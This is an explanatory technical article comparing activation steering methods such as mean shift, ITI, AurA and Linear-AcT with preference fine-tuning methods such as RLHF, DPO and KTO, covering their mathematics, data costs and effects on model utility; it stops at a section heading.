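# Steering Generative Models Through Their Activations Instead of Fine-Tuning on Preference Pairs

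## What is the difference between steering activations and fine-tuning on preferences?

Generative models are programs that learn from very large collections of examples to produce text or images. The best known are large language models, which first learn to predict the next piece of a text, a phase called pretraining. Because the training data contain insults as well as recipes, a pretrained model will readily continue either, so developers adjust its behaviour afterwards. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Much of this training relies on preferences, which are records of which of two answers people (or other models) judged better. Users can also reword the prompt. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes activation steering as a third option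 besides changing a model's inputs and updating its weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations, the numbers that the model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an output.

### Inside the model, layer by layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of similar layers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "I hate you because" as an example. The model first splits this prompt into tokens, here one per word, and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the small version of GPT-2, the model studied in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022), each vector holds 768 numbers and the stack has 12 layers.

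The four vectors then pass through the model's layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier positions to each vector, so the vector at "because" comes to reflect "hate" and "you". A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text, and computes the next token in the same way.

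The numbers in these vectors are activations. They differ from prompt to prompt and from position to position, while the weights by which the layers multiply them stay the same. An intervention sits between two layers. Its simplest form is

h′ = h + λv

where h is the vector that leaves one layer, v is a steering vector of the same length, λ is the strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. Turner and colleagues obtained v by running the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. Without the vector, the model continued their prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With it, the continuation was a declaration of love. One striking sample proves little about reliability, but it does show the kind of change that a single addition can cause.

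Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) write the general case of activation steering as a chain in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*. A prompt x goes through the first frozen layer f₁, then a small inserted map T₁, then the next frozen layer f₂, then T₂, and so on up to the output. If a method intervenes at only one layer, every other T returns its input unchanged.

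Where a steering vector is added matters a great deal. Subramani and colleagues searched for vectors that would make GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence, and scored the result with BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 is a perfect match. Adding a vector in layer 6 or 7 at every step scored 100. Adding it at the embedding, before the first layer, scored about 34, and adding it just before the output scored under 7. They suspect that the embedding captures only low-level information about words, and that too little of the network remains after the output stage to process a change made there.

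### Once in the weights, or at every step in the activations

Fine-tuning happens before anyone uses the model. The developer repeatedly runs the model on training examples, measures the error with a loss function, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Given "I hate you because", the fine-tuned model will compute different activations from the original because its weights have changed, but generating text requires no extra steps.

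Steering changes a model's activations during generation and leaves its weights as they were. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) add their vector at every token after the user's prompt, so each new word comes from altered activations. Turner and colleagues add theirs at only some positions, and attention carries the effect to later ones. In both cases, setting λ to zero restores the original model exactly, and the same copy of the weights can serve one request with steering and the next without it.

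The boundary between steering and fine-tuning is not entirely sharp, because some steering can be rewritten as a change to the weights. *Whispering Experts* (2024) introduced AurA, a method that scales down selected activations, and pointed out that for a layer computing z = Wx + b, scaling one activation is the same as scaling one row of W and one entry of b. Adding a shift also gives an ordinary layer, since ωz + β equals (ωW)x + (ωb + β). Apple's *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, a plain-language account of its researchers' method, notes that such interventions can typically be merged into the weights. However, merging fixes the strength and applies the change at every position, so it does not suit a vector meant only for the tokens after the prompt. Even after a merge, the two approaches differ in the size and form of the change. Steering of this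 kind fits one or two numbers per activation, whereas ordinary fine-tuning may change any weight in the network.

### Preference pairs, contrast pairs and unpaired examples

A developer who wants a less toxic model could use preference pairs as data. To create a pair, the model answers a prompt such as "My neighbour's dog barks all night, what should I tell him?" twice. If one answer suggests a friendly talk and the other an insult, an annotator might mark the friendly one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the standard procedure. The label records only which answer the annotator preferred. Both answers might be rude, one less so, and the annotator might also have chosen based on helpfulness or length.

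Researchers can build a contrast pair without asking an annotator which text is better. For example, "Your argument is wrong, and you are an idiot" and "Your argument is wrong, and here is why" share a topic and an opening but differ in toxicity. Neither sentence is marked as better, so a researcher could also use the pair to make a model ruder. Panickssery and colleagues made their paired texts as similar as possible by using the same multiple-choice question in both and changing only the answer letter at the end.

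Unpaired examples have even looser requirements. For their toxicity experiments, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues took 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from the Jigsaw dataset. The sentences don't have to match in topic, so nobody has to write a polite version of each insult. Researchers only need to sort existing text into a source set, to move away from, and a target set, to move towards.

Matching the texts helps because topic and length then appear equally on both sides and cancel out. If the toxic set is mostly about football and the other mostly about taxes, the vector will also point partly toward football. If a method only subtracts and averages, shuffling the pairs within the same texts produces the same vector, because the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference between the two averages.

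### Two choices that make four combinations

The choice between changing weights and changing activations is separate from the choice between paired and unpaired examples, and a named method exists for each combination. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, updates the weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also updates the weights but learns from single outputs, each labeled desirable or undesirable. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO), which uses preference pairs and a loss like DPO's but trains only a steering vector. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and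 colleagues, 2024) introduces Linear-AcT, which fits a scale and a shift for each activation from unpaired source and target sets.

| | Paired data | Unpaired data |
|---|---|---|
| **Change the weights** | DPO: two answers to one prompt, one preferred | KTO: single outputs, each desirable or undesirable |
| **Change the activations** | BiPO: two answers to one prompt, one showing the target behaviour | Linear-AcT: a source set and a target set |

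Writers often confuse whether data are paired with whether they record a preference. The abstract of the final version of *LinEAS* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) calls for steering with "unpaired data (i.e., without explicit preference)". But KTO uses unpaired data with an explicit judgement on every item, while the matched examples in a contrast pair carry no judgement. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO as learning from unpaired binary signals, where DPO relies on pairs. Cao and colleagues make the reverse error when they refer to the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues as preference data, since those pairs record which answer shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and not which one anybody preferred.

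Linear-AcT and DPO differ both in the data they use and in whether they change activations or weights, so either difference could explain a gap in their results. Comparisons within one row or column of the table are easier to interpret. Ethayarajh and colleagues made one within the top row when they split n preference pairs into 2n separately labelled outputs and trained the weights on those.

Some steering methods also require training. Panickssery and colleagues' method needs only forward passes, in which the model reads text and the researcher records activations. BiPO and LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering) compute gradients and optimise step by step, as fine-tuning does, but adjust far fewer numbers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts current steering methods partly on this basis, into those that require no optimisation, those that optimise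 an intervention directly, and those that train a second network to produce interventions on request.

### Utility, or what else the change disturbs

Both steering and fine-tuning can damage abilities they weren't meant to change. Utility is how well the model still does everything else, and researchers usually measure it with two numbers.

The first is accuracy on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities and other fields. Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues report "5-shot" accuracy, meaning the prompt includes five solved examples before each question. Panickssery and colleagues instead sampled ten questions per subject, cut the options to two, and reported the average probability the model gave the correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

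The second is perplexity, which measures how badly a text surprises a model. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

and a perplexity of 14 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 14 tokens at every step. Lower is better. Rodríguez and colleagues compute it on a fixed set of 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, so a rise after steering indicates that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary prose. Turner and colleagues also use perplexity in another way, letting a separate GPT-3 model score the text that the steered model has written, as a test of fluency. The two uses share a name and answer different questions.

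Perplexity can even reflect the intended effect of steering. Turner and colleagues added a vector for the topic of weddings and measured perplexity on sentences from the web. It fell on sentences about weddings and stayed about the same on the rest.

Apple's results on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, give an idea of the usual size of these effects. Linear-AcT reduced toxic output by a factor of 7.5, while perplexity rose from 13.98 to 14.79 and MMLU accuracy fell from 53.1% to 51.3%. The MMLU loss was modest but the largest among the four steering methods compared. Linear-AcT also removed the most toxicity.

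A toxicity score alone would hide such trade-offs. Rodríguez and colleagues observe that random sentences are not toxic, so a broken model that produces word salad gets an excellent toxicity score. They therefore discounted the results of two competing methods that had badly degraded the model. MMLU and perplexity detect this kind of collapse but can miss subtler damage, such as when a model still answers multiple-choice questions correctly but its free-form answers drift away from the question. Yang and colleagues therefore also test fluency, relevance to the instruction, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). There is less agreement on what to measure for images, and Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that utility is harder to assess in diffusion models, the main type of image generator.

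### A short history

By 2016, image researchers had shifted activations along a direction for smiles. In language models, Subramani and colleagues used the term "steering vector" in 2022 for a vector, found by gradient descent, that makes a frozen GPT-2 produce one particular sentence. They also subtracted the average vector of 100 negative Yelp reviews from that of 100 positive ones, or the reverse, and used the difference to flip the sentiment of new sentences, so unmatched sets were in use from the start. In 2023, Turner and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a single subtraction between the activations of two prompts. That December, Panickssery and colleagues extended this to hundreds of contrast pairs, partly to reduce noise. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, from the same month, needs only examples of the desired behaviour because it subtracts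 the constant offset that a model's activations share. AurA followed in 2024. It compares toxic with non-toxic text to find neurons, the individual units of a layer, whose activations distinguish the two, and dampens each neuron according to how well it separates them. A few months later, Linear-AcT fitted both a scale and a shift to two unmatched sets, one layer at a time in order. In 2025, LinEAS used the same kind of map but trained the maps for all layers together.

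## What does preference fine-tuning cost in data and computation?

The standard way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and DPO and KTO are attempts to get similar results with fewer parts. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then collect preference pairs made from this model's answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the annotators chose. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

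### From comparisons to a trained model

An annotator who picks one of two answers doesn't give either a score, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Developers usually take the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y). The probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

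The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the friendly answer about the barking dog has a reward of 2 and the insulting one has a reward of 0.5, σ turns the difference of 1.5 into an 82% chance that an annotator prefers the friendly one. Rewards of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, because only the difference matters.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. This loss is small when the winning answer scores much higher than the losing one.

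In the last phase the language model, now called the policy and written π, generates answers to new prompts. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a few answers that happen to score well.

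### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective. For any given reward, the policy that maximises it has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. That sum has far too many terms to compute, so the formula is of little use for generating text. But one can solve it for the reward:

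r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Choosing the policy that makes the annotators' recorded choices most probable then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

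Every quantity in the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, apart from β, is a probability that a language model assigns to an existing text, so training needs neither a separate reward model nor newly generated answers.

Invented numbers for the barking dog example show how the loss changes. The reference model gives the friendly answer a log-probability of −40 and the insult −38, so the insult is about seven times as likely. The policy starts identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some updates, the policy gives the friendly answer −37 and the insult −43. The log-ratios are then 3 and −5, and with β = 0.1 the input to σ is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The loss has fallen to 0.371, and the friendly answer is about 400 times as likely as the insult.

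DPO raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's with a weight that has fallen from 0.5 at the start of training to σ(−0.8) = 0.31, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate. Even with the weight, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Values of −42 and −48 would give the same loss of 0.371, although the friendly answer would be less likely than before training.

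### The price of a pair

Public preference datasets vary widely in size. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) lists 18,000 samples for HelpSteer3, 45,000 for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 385,000 for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which infers preferences from Reddit scores. The largest collections now rely mostly on AI labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People checked labels only in the first stage, for about one million pairs, and language models and reward models filtered the rest.

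Estimates of the price per label go back to 2023. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared GPT-4's fees with Google Cloud's rate for human annotation, leaving out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labelling. *HRLAIF* (2024) compared the price of using three human annotators per pair with the price of using GPT-3.5. Banerjee and colleagues based their price for human labels on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) priced labels on single TikTok comments for hate speech detection. Labelling single comments is closer than comparing pairs to the sorting that steering with unpaired examples requires.

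| Source | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 per pair | $0.06 per pair |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 per pair | ¥0.32 for nine answers to one prompt |
| Banerjee and colleagues | about $1.30 per pair | $0.01 to $0.02 per pair |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 per comment | about $0.001 per comment |

Banerjee and colleagues' price for AI-labelled pairs includes writing the prompts and both answers. Nearly all of it went on judging, because they collected 32 votes per pair from their judge model. For images, *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) puts the cost of labelling one large set by hand at about $48,000, and the cost of labelling a synthetic counterpart with reward models at under $20.

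Banerjee and colleagues tested whether cheaper AI-labelled preference pairs produce worse models than human-labelled pairs. They spent equal sums on each kind and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT followed by DPO. They measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer. With AI-labelled pairs, most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars of spending. The same budgets covered only 76 to 769 human-labelled pairs, and models trained on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, barely improved. Training on 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, which cost $13,000, beat the best AI-labelled result on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summarization, human-labelled data did not match AI-labelled data at any budget tested.

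The judge in this test was a language model, so it may favour the same kinds of response as the model that labelled the training pairs. Banerjee and colleagues checked it on 50 helpfulness comparisons. It agreed with two of the study's authors 72% and 76% of the time, while the two agreed with each other 80% of the time. This agreement is reassuring, but the sample is small. Human labels weren't uniformly reliable either, since training on those in SHP left every model below its untrained baseline.

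AI labelling has made preference pairs much cheaper for general qualities such as helpfulness. Ten thousand AI-labelled pairs cost $100 to $200, while human-labelled ones would cost $13,000. Steering is cheaper still, since paying people eight cents a sentence to sort 64 sentences would cost about $5, but a difference of $100 or $200 will matter to few projects. Some tasks still need the more expensive human pairs because the available AI judge isn't good enough. In *HRLAIF*, basic AI labelling picked the right answer on only about 56% of mathematics prompts, and a multi-stage procedure raised that to 80%. Those labels came from GPT-3.5, so current judges should do better, but the problem will recur wherever a judge cannot reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

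Training on AI-made pairs can also make a model's outputs less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, treated a stronger model's summary as the winner and the dataset's original summary as the loser, so the pairs needed no judging. Llama-3.1-8B trained on these pairs with DPO reached a win rate of 78.5% on news articles, compared with 58.1% when DPO used human preferences about Reddit summaries. Training on a tenth of the synthetic pairs gave 77.1%. However, a measure of how much 16 summaries of the same text differ in meaning fell from 0.24 to below 0.1. About 10% of the summaries followed a stock pattern that began with "The article discusses", roughly the same rate as in the stronger model's writing.

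### Fine-tuning on single outputs

KTO does without pairs altogether. Ethayarajh and colleagues keep DPO's log-ratio, r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), but compare it with a reference point z₀ instead of with a rival answer. The loss for a single output is

good output: w_good · [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ]

bad output: w_bad · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) ]

z₀ represents the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which KTO estimates by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch and averaging their log-ratios. If the policy makes all kinds of text more probable, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves, so the policy has to favour good outputs specifically. The two weights correct for imbalance between good and bad outputs. With one good output for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues would set w_good between 10 and 15 and w_bad to 1.

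The same 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a set of AI-labelled preferences called UltraFeedback, solved 53.5% of the school mathematics questions in GSM8K after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. On MMLU the gap was only 0.4 points. KTO might have benefited from the hidden pairing in this data, but it still reached 50.0% on GSM8K when trained on just one of the two outputs for each prompt. In another test, KTO outperformed DPO even after 90% of the good outputs were removed.

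Independent comparisons are less favourable to KTO. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on human preferences about Reddit summaries and found win rates of 89.9% for DPO and 81.1% for KTO. KTO did better on safety with a different model, OLMo-3-7B. Without SFT beforehand, 76.5% of that model's responses to prompts about violence were safe after KTO and 58.1% after DPO, though DPO is known to depend more on SFT. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO and KTO were strongest on factual accuracy, while PPO and DPO were strongest on safety.

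Label noise may explain part of this disagreement. KTO's updates shrink towards zero for outputs whose log-ratio is very high or very low. If an answer is labelled good but the policy gives it a very low probability, the label may be wrong, and the answer has little effect on KTO's training. Difficult but correct examples can have little effect for the same reason. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better when preferences are consistent and contain little noise.

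Other data come with a score, such as a star rating or a number of upvotes. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) counted thousands of such datasets on the Hugging Face hub and fewer than 50 with paired completions. In their example of hate speech, training on pairs requires an acceptable alternative for every hateful text, while training on scores only requires marking the text as hateful.

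Their method, causal preference optimization (CPO), estimates how readers would on average score the model's output by reweighting texts that people have already read:

value = average of [ P_model(text) / P_shown(text) ] × score

P_shown is the probability that a reader was shown the text. If training doubles the model's probability for a highly rated text, that text counts twice as much, so maximising the value moves probability towards texts that readers liked. This works cleanly only when readers receive texts at random, as on many crowdsourcing platforms. On an open forum, people who enjoy hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly, so a model could learn from their ratings that hateful text is good.

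A second version of CPO adds a model that predicts scores for newly generated text, which makes the estimate less noisy. Lin and colleagues report that their methods outperformed the baselines they tested. DPO cannot use these datasets without modification.

### Gradients, memory and the reference model

All of these methods train with gradients, so each step must store the model's activations and work backwards through the layers to calculate how each trainable weight should change. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, not counting gradients or activations. The usual optimiser also keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. Using a LoRA adapter reduces the memory needed for gradients and running averages because it trains far fewer weights, but the backward pass still has to go through the frozen layers.

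RLHF is the most demanding method. It typically needs a policy, a reference model and a reward model (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024, *Would I Lie To You?*). PPO adds a value network, which estimates how much reward to expect. The policy must also generate new answers throughout training, one token at a time. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it trains on existing answers. Since the reference model never changes, developers can compute its probabilities once and store them.

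Some methods drop the reference model. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), SimPO uses the policy's own log-probabilities, adjusted for length, as the reward. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary SFT, merging the two stages. Dropping the reference model can reduce quality. In the UltraFeedback experiment, ORPO scored 36.5% on GSM8K, below DPO's 40.0%. KTO without a reference model scored 47.5%, six points below standard KTO. This version of KTO also used the least memory of the methods that Ethayarajh and colleagues considered, partly because a batch of single outputs is half the size of a batch of pairs.

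Even small models need many hours of training. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović trained a model with 551 million parameters on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Supervised fine-tuning took about 16 hours. Preference training took about 46 hours for 23,040 steps of 64 pairs each, although that run also taught the model to score its own answers. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours in total to compare human and AI labels, even though they trained only LoRA adapters.

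### What the expense buys

Preference training can improve qualities that are hard to capture in two small sets of examples. A good summary keeps the important points of one text, so good summaries share no particular wording or tone. Two unmatched sets of 32 summaries could hardly convey what makes a summary good, but thousands of preference pairs can show it across many different texts. The trained weights can then respond differently to each prompt, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same change every time.

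Preference fine-tuning can improve a model substantially, but training on too little data can make it worse. In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues on Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 59.6% with SFT alone and 89.9% when DPO was added. Banerjee and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 41% to 20% on summarization after training on 230 human preference pairs, and needed about 6,000 pairs to recover.

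Good examples can be enough to produce the improvement without comparisons. When Karouzos and colleagues trained on the stronger model's news summaries, SFT on the winning summaries alone reached a win rate of 83.4%, while SFT and DPO together, which also used the losing summaries, reached 78.5%.

Preference training can also make models less useful. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović cite earlier studies in which it lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks, and in which models with fewer than a billion parameters did better with SFT alone. The improvements depend on where the preferences came from. The model that won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit posts won only 58.1% on news articles. Another model, trained on preferences from an engineering forum, was asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, and wrote mostly about dripping fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire.

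## How can two unmatched sets of examples give an intervention?

Running a model on a source set and a target set gives two lists of activations for each neuron. Steering methods differ in how they use these lists to change the neuron's activations during generation.

A sentence of ten tokens gives each neuron ten values, so the researcher first has to reduce them to one. Rodríguez and colleagues compared several ways of doing this for Linear-AcT on Gemma-2-2B. Without steering, 4.17% of the model's outputs were toxic and its MMLU accuracy was 53.1%. Using only the last token's value cut toxicity to 0.47%, but accuracy fell to 48.5%. Averaging over the tokens gave a much better trade-off, with 0.70% toxicity and 51.9% accuracy, and they used averages in their other experiments.

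### The mean shift

The simplest intervention is the mean shift. If a neuron's source values average m_a and its target values average m_b, the mean shift changes an activation a to

T(a) = a + (m_b − m_a)

Doing this for every neuron in a layer amounts to adding a steering vector. Averaging the differences within pairs, as Panickssery and colleagues do, gives the same vector:

(1/n) Σ (b_i − a_i) = (1/n) Σ b_i − (1/n) Σ a_i = m_b − m_a

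For example, suppose a neuron takes the values 0, 2 and 4 on three source sentences, and 5, 6 and 7 on three target sentences. Pairing them in this order gives differences of 5, 4 and 3, which average 4. Pairing 0 with 7, 2 with 5 and 4 with 6 gives differences of 7, 3 and 2, which also average 4. The two sets don't need to be the same size, although choosing matched texts can make the averages less noisy.

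The mean shift moves every activation by the same amount. In the example it turns 0, 2 and 4 into 4, 6 and 8. Their average now matches the target set's average of 6, but they are spread twice as widely. Two of the three lie outside the target's range of 5 to 7. Rodríguez and colleagues worry that later layers will receive values unlike those they processed in training, which could make the model behave unpredictably. They measured the spread of activations in Gemma-2-2B and found that it differed between toxic and non-toxic sentences.

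### Finding a direction with a classifier

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model more truthful by changing its attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), first identifies heads whose output differs between true and false statements. For data, they split TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, into 5,918 question-and-answer texts, each labelled true or false.

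For every head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear classifier to recognise true answers from the head's output at the last token:

p(true) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the head's output, θ is the list of weights that the classifier learns, and σ is the same function that turns reward differences into probabilities in preference training. Many heads did no better than guessing. The best one reached 83.3% accuracy on texts that the classifier had not seen. ITI keeps the K most accurate heads and, at every token the model generates, adds to each head's output

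α · s · θ

where θ now has length one, s is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength. Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15 after a search. A strength of 15 moves the output by 15 standard deviations, far beyond the normal variation in the examples.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier's direction θ with the difference between the average true and average false activations, which is a mean shift restricted to the chosen heads. On a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, the unsteered model got 30.5%. At their best strengths, a random direction got 31.2%, the classifier's direction 34.8%, and the difference of averages 42.3%. The classifier's direction did worse than the difference of averages possibly because it only has to separate the two sets reliably. The sets may lie close together along that direction,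 and pushing activations along it may then do little to turn one kind of answer into the other.

Selecting which heads to shift also helped. When Li and colleagues shifted all heads at once, their best score was 35.4%. In later comparisons, Rodríguez and colleagues used the classifier version of ITI and treated the version that uses averages as a form of mean shift.

### Dampening the neurons that detect toxicity

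AurA, the method in *Whispering Experts*, measures how well each neuron detects toxicity and adds nothing to the activations. The researchers record each neuron's highest value in each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from the Jigsaw dataset. They then compute the neuron's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gives a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. The score is 0.5 for a neuron that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect detector.

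AurA multiplies the activation of every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by

1 − 2 · (AUROC − 0.5)

and leaves the other neurons alone. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its activation, and one with 0.95 keeps a tenth.

The gradual scale matters because there are many weak detectors. In MPT-7B, an open language model, setting all neurons with an AUROC above 0.5 to zero raised perplexity from about 6 to over 1,000. Halving the activations of a smaller, carefully chosen group reduced toxicity 2.3 times and raised perplexity by 0.92, but the researchers had to search for both the number of neurons and the factor. AurA needs no search, and on the same model it reduced toxicity 1.8 times and raised perplexity by 0.34. Dampening randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, so the AUROC scores do identify neurons that matter for toxic text.

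Gently dampening neurons did not always work better than setting them to zero. On Mistral-7B, AurA reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.2, while zeroing a well-chosen group of neurons reduced it by a factor of 3.7 with a slightly smaller rise in perplexity. The gap in toxicity was similar on Llama 2, but zeroing also lowered scores on common-sense questions by four points. *Whispering Experts* suggests that the cause may be a different type of feed-forward layer in newer models.

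AurA uses the harmless comments only to score the neurons, so it has no target value for them. If a neuron's values were 5, 6 and 7 on toxic comments and 0, 2 and 4 on harmless ones, it would be a perfect detector and AurA would set it to 0, even though it averages 2 on harmless text. If the two lists were swapped, the AUROC would be 0 and AurA would leave the neuron unchanged, although it would separate the two sets just as well.

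### Matching values by rank

Linear-AcT is designed to give the source activations both the average and the spread of the target activations. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For single numbers, the best solution moves the lowest source value to the lowest target value, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on. If the cost is the squared distance, moving 0 to 5 and 2 to 6 gives a total cost of 5² + 4² = 41, while moving 0 to 6 and 2 to 5 gives 6² + 3² = 45.

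Following these ranks exactly would require storing a whole curve for each neuron. Gemma-2-2B has about 120,000 neurons in just the type of layer where Linear-AcT worked best on toxicity. A map that also took account of how neurons vary together would, as Rodríguez and colleagues explain, need far too much data and slow down generation. They therefore treat each neuron separately and replace its curve with a straight line:

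T(a) = ωa + β

To find the line, Linear-AcT sorts the n source values and the n target values from lowest to highest and pairs them by rank. It then chooses ω and β to minimise the squared errors

Σ (b₍ᵢ₎ − ωa₍ᵢ₎ − β)²

where a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the values with rank i. This is ordinary least squares, the usual way to draw a line through points. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, so the line always sends the source average to the target average. Let ã and b̃ stand for the sorted values after subtracting their own averages. Substituting β leaves Σ (b̃ − ωã)² to minimise, and setting its derivative with respect to ω to zero gives

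ω = Σ ãb̃ / Σ ã²

In the example, the source values 0, 2 and 4 have an average of 2, so ã is −2, 0 and 2. The target values 5, 6 and 7 have an average of 6, so b̃ is −1, 0 and 1. Then

ω = (2 + 0 + 2) / (4 + 0 + 4) = 0.5 and β = 6 − 0.5 · 2 = 5

The map T(a) = 0.5a + 5 turns 0, 2 and 4 into the target values 5, 6 and 7. Real lists rarely fit a line perfectly, but the fitted line still corrects most of the difference in their spread.

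The formula for ω differs between versions of the paper. In early preprints, Rodríguez and colleagues divided by the target's sum of squares, Σ b̃², instead of the source's, Σ ã². In the example, that gives ω = 4/2 = 2 and turns 0, 2 and 4 into 2, 6 and 10, which doubles the spread when it should halve it. The version published at the ICLR 2025 machine learning conference divides by Σ ã², which minimises the squared errors.

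Linear-AcT has to sort the values before pairing them, whereas the mean shift doesn't depend on their order. If Linear-AcT paired values in the order the sentences arrived, a high source value would be as likely to be paired with a low target value as with a high one. Across all six ways of pairing the example's values, ω averages zero. A line with ω = 0 would set every activation to 6 and erase whatever the neuron encoded about the text.

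This method pairs values by rank separately at each neuron. The toxic sentence with the lowest value at one neuron may have the highest at the next, so its partner changes from neuron to neuron. The two sets therefore don't need to contain matched sentences.

Other methods have the same form. Rodríguez and colleagues show that the mean shift and ITI fix ω at 1 and differ only in how they set β, while AurA fixes β at 0 and changes ω. The mean shift is the right special case when the source and target values have the same spread.

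### Fitting one layer after another

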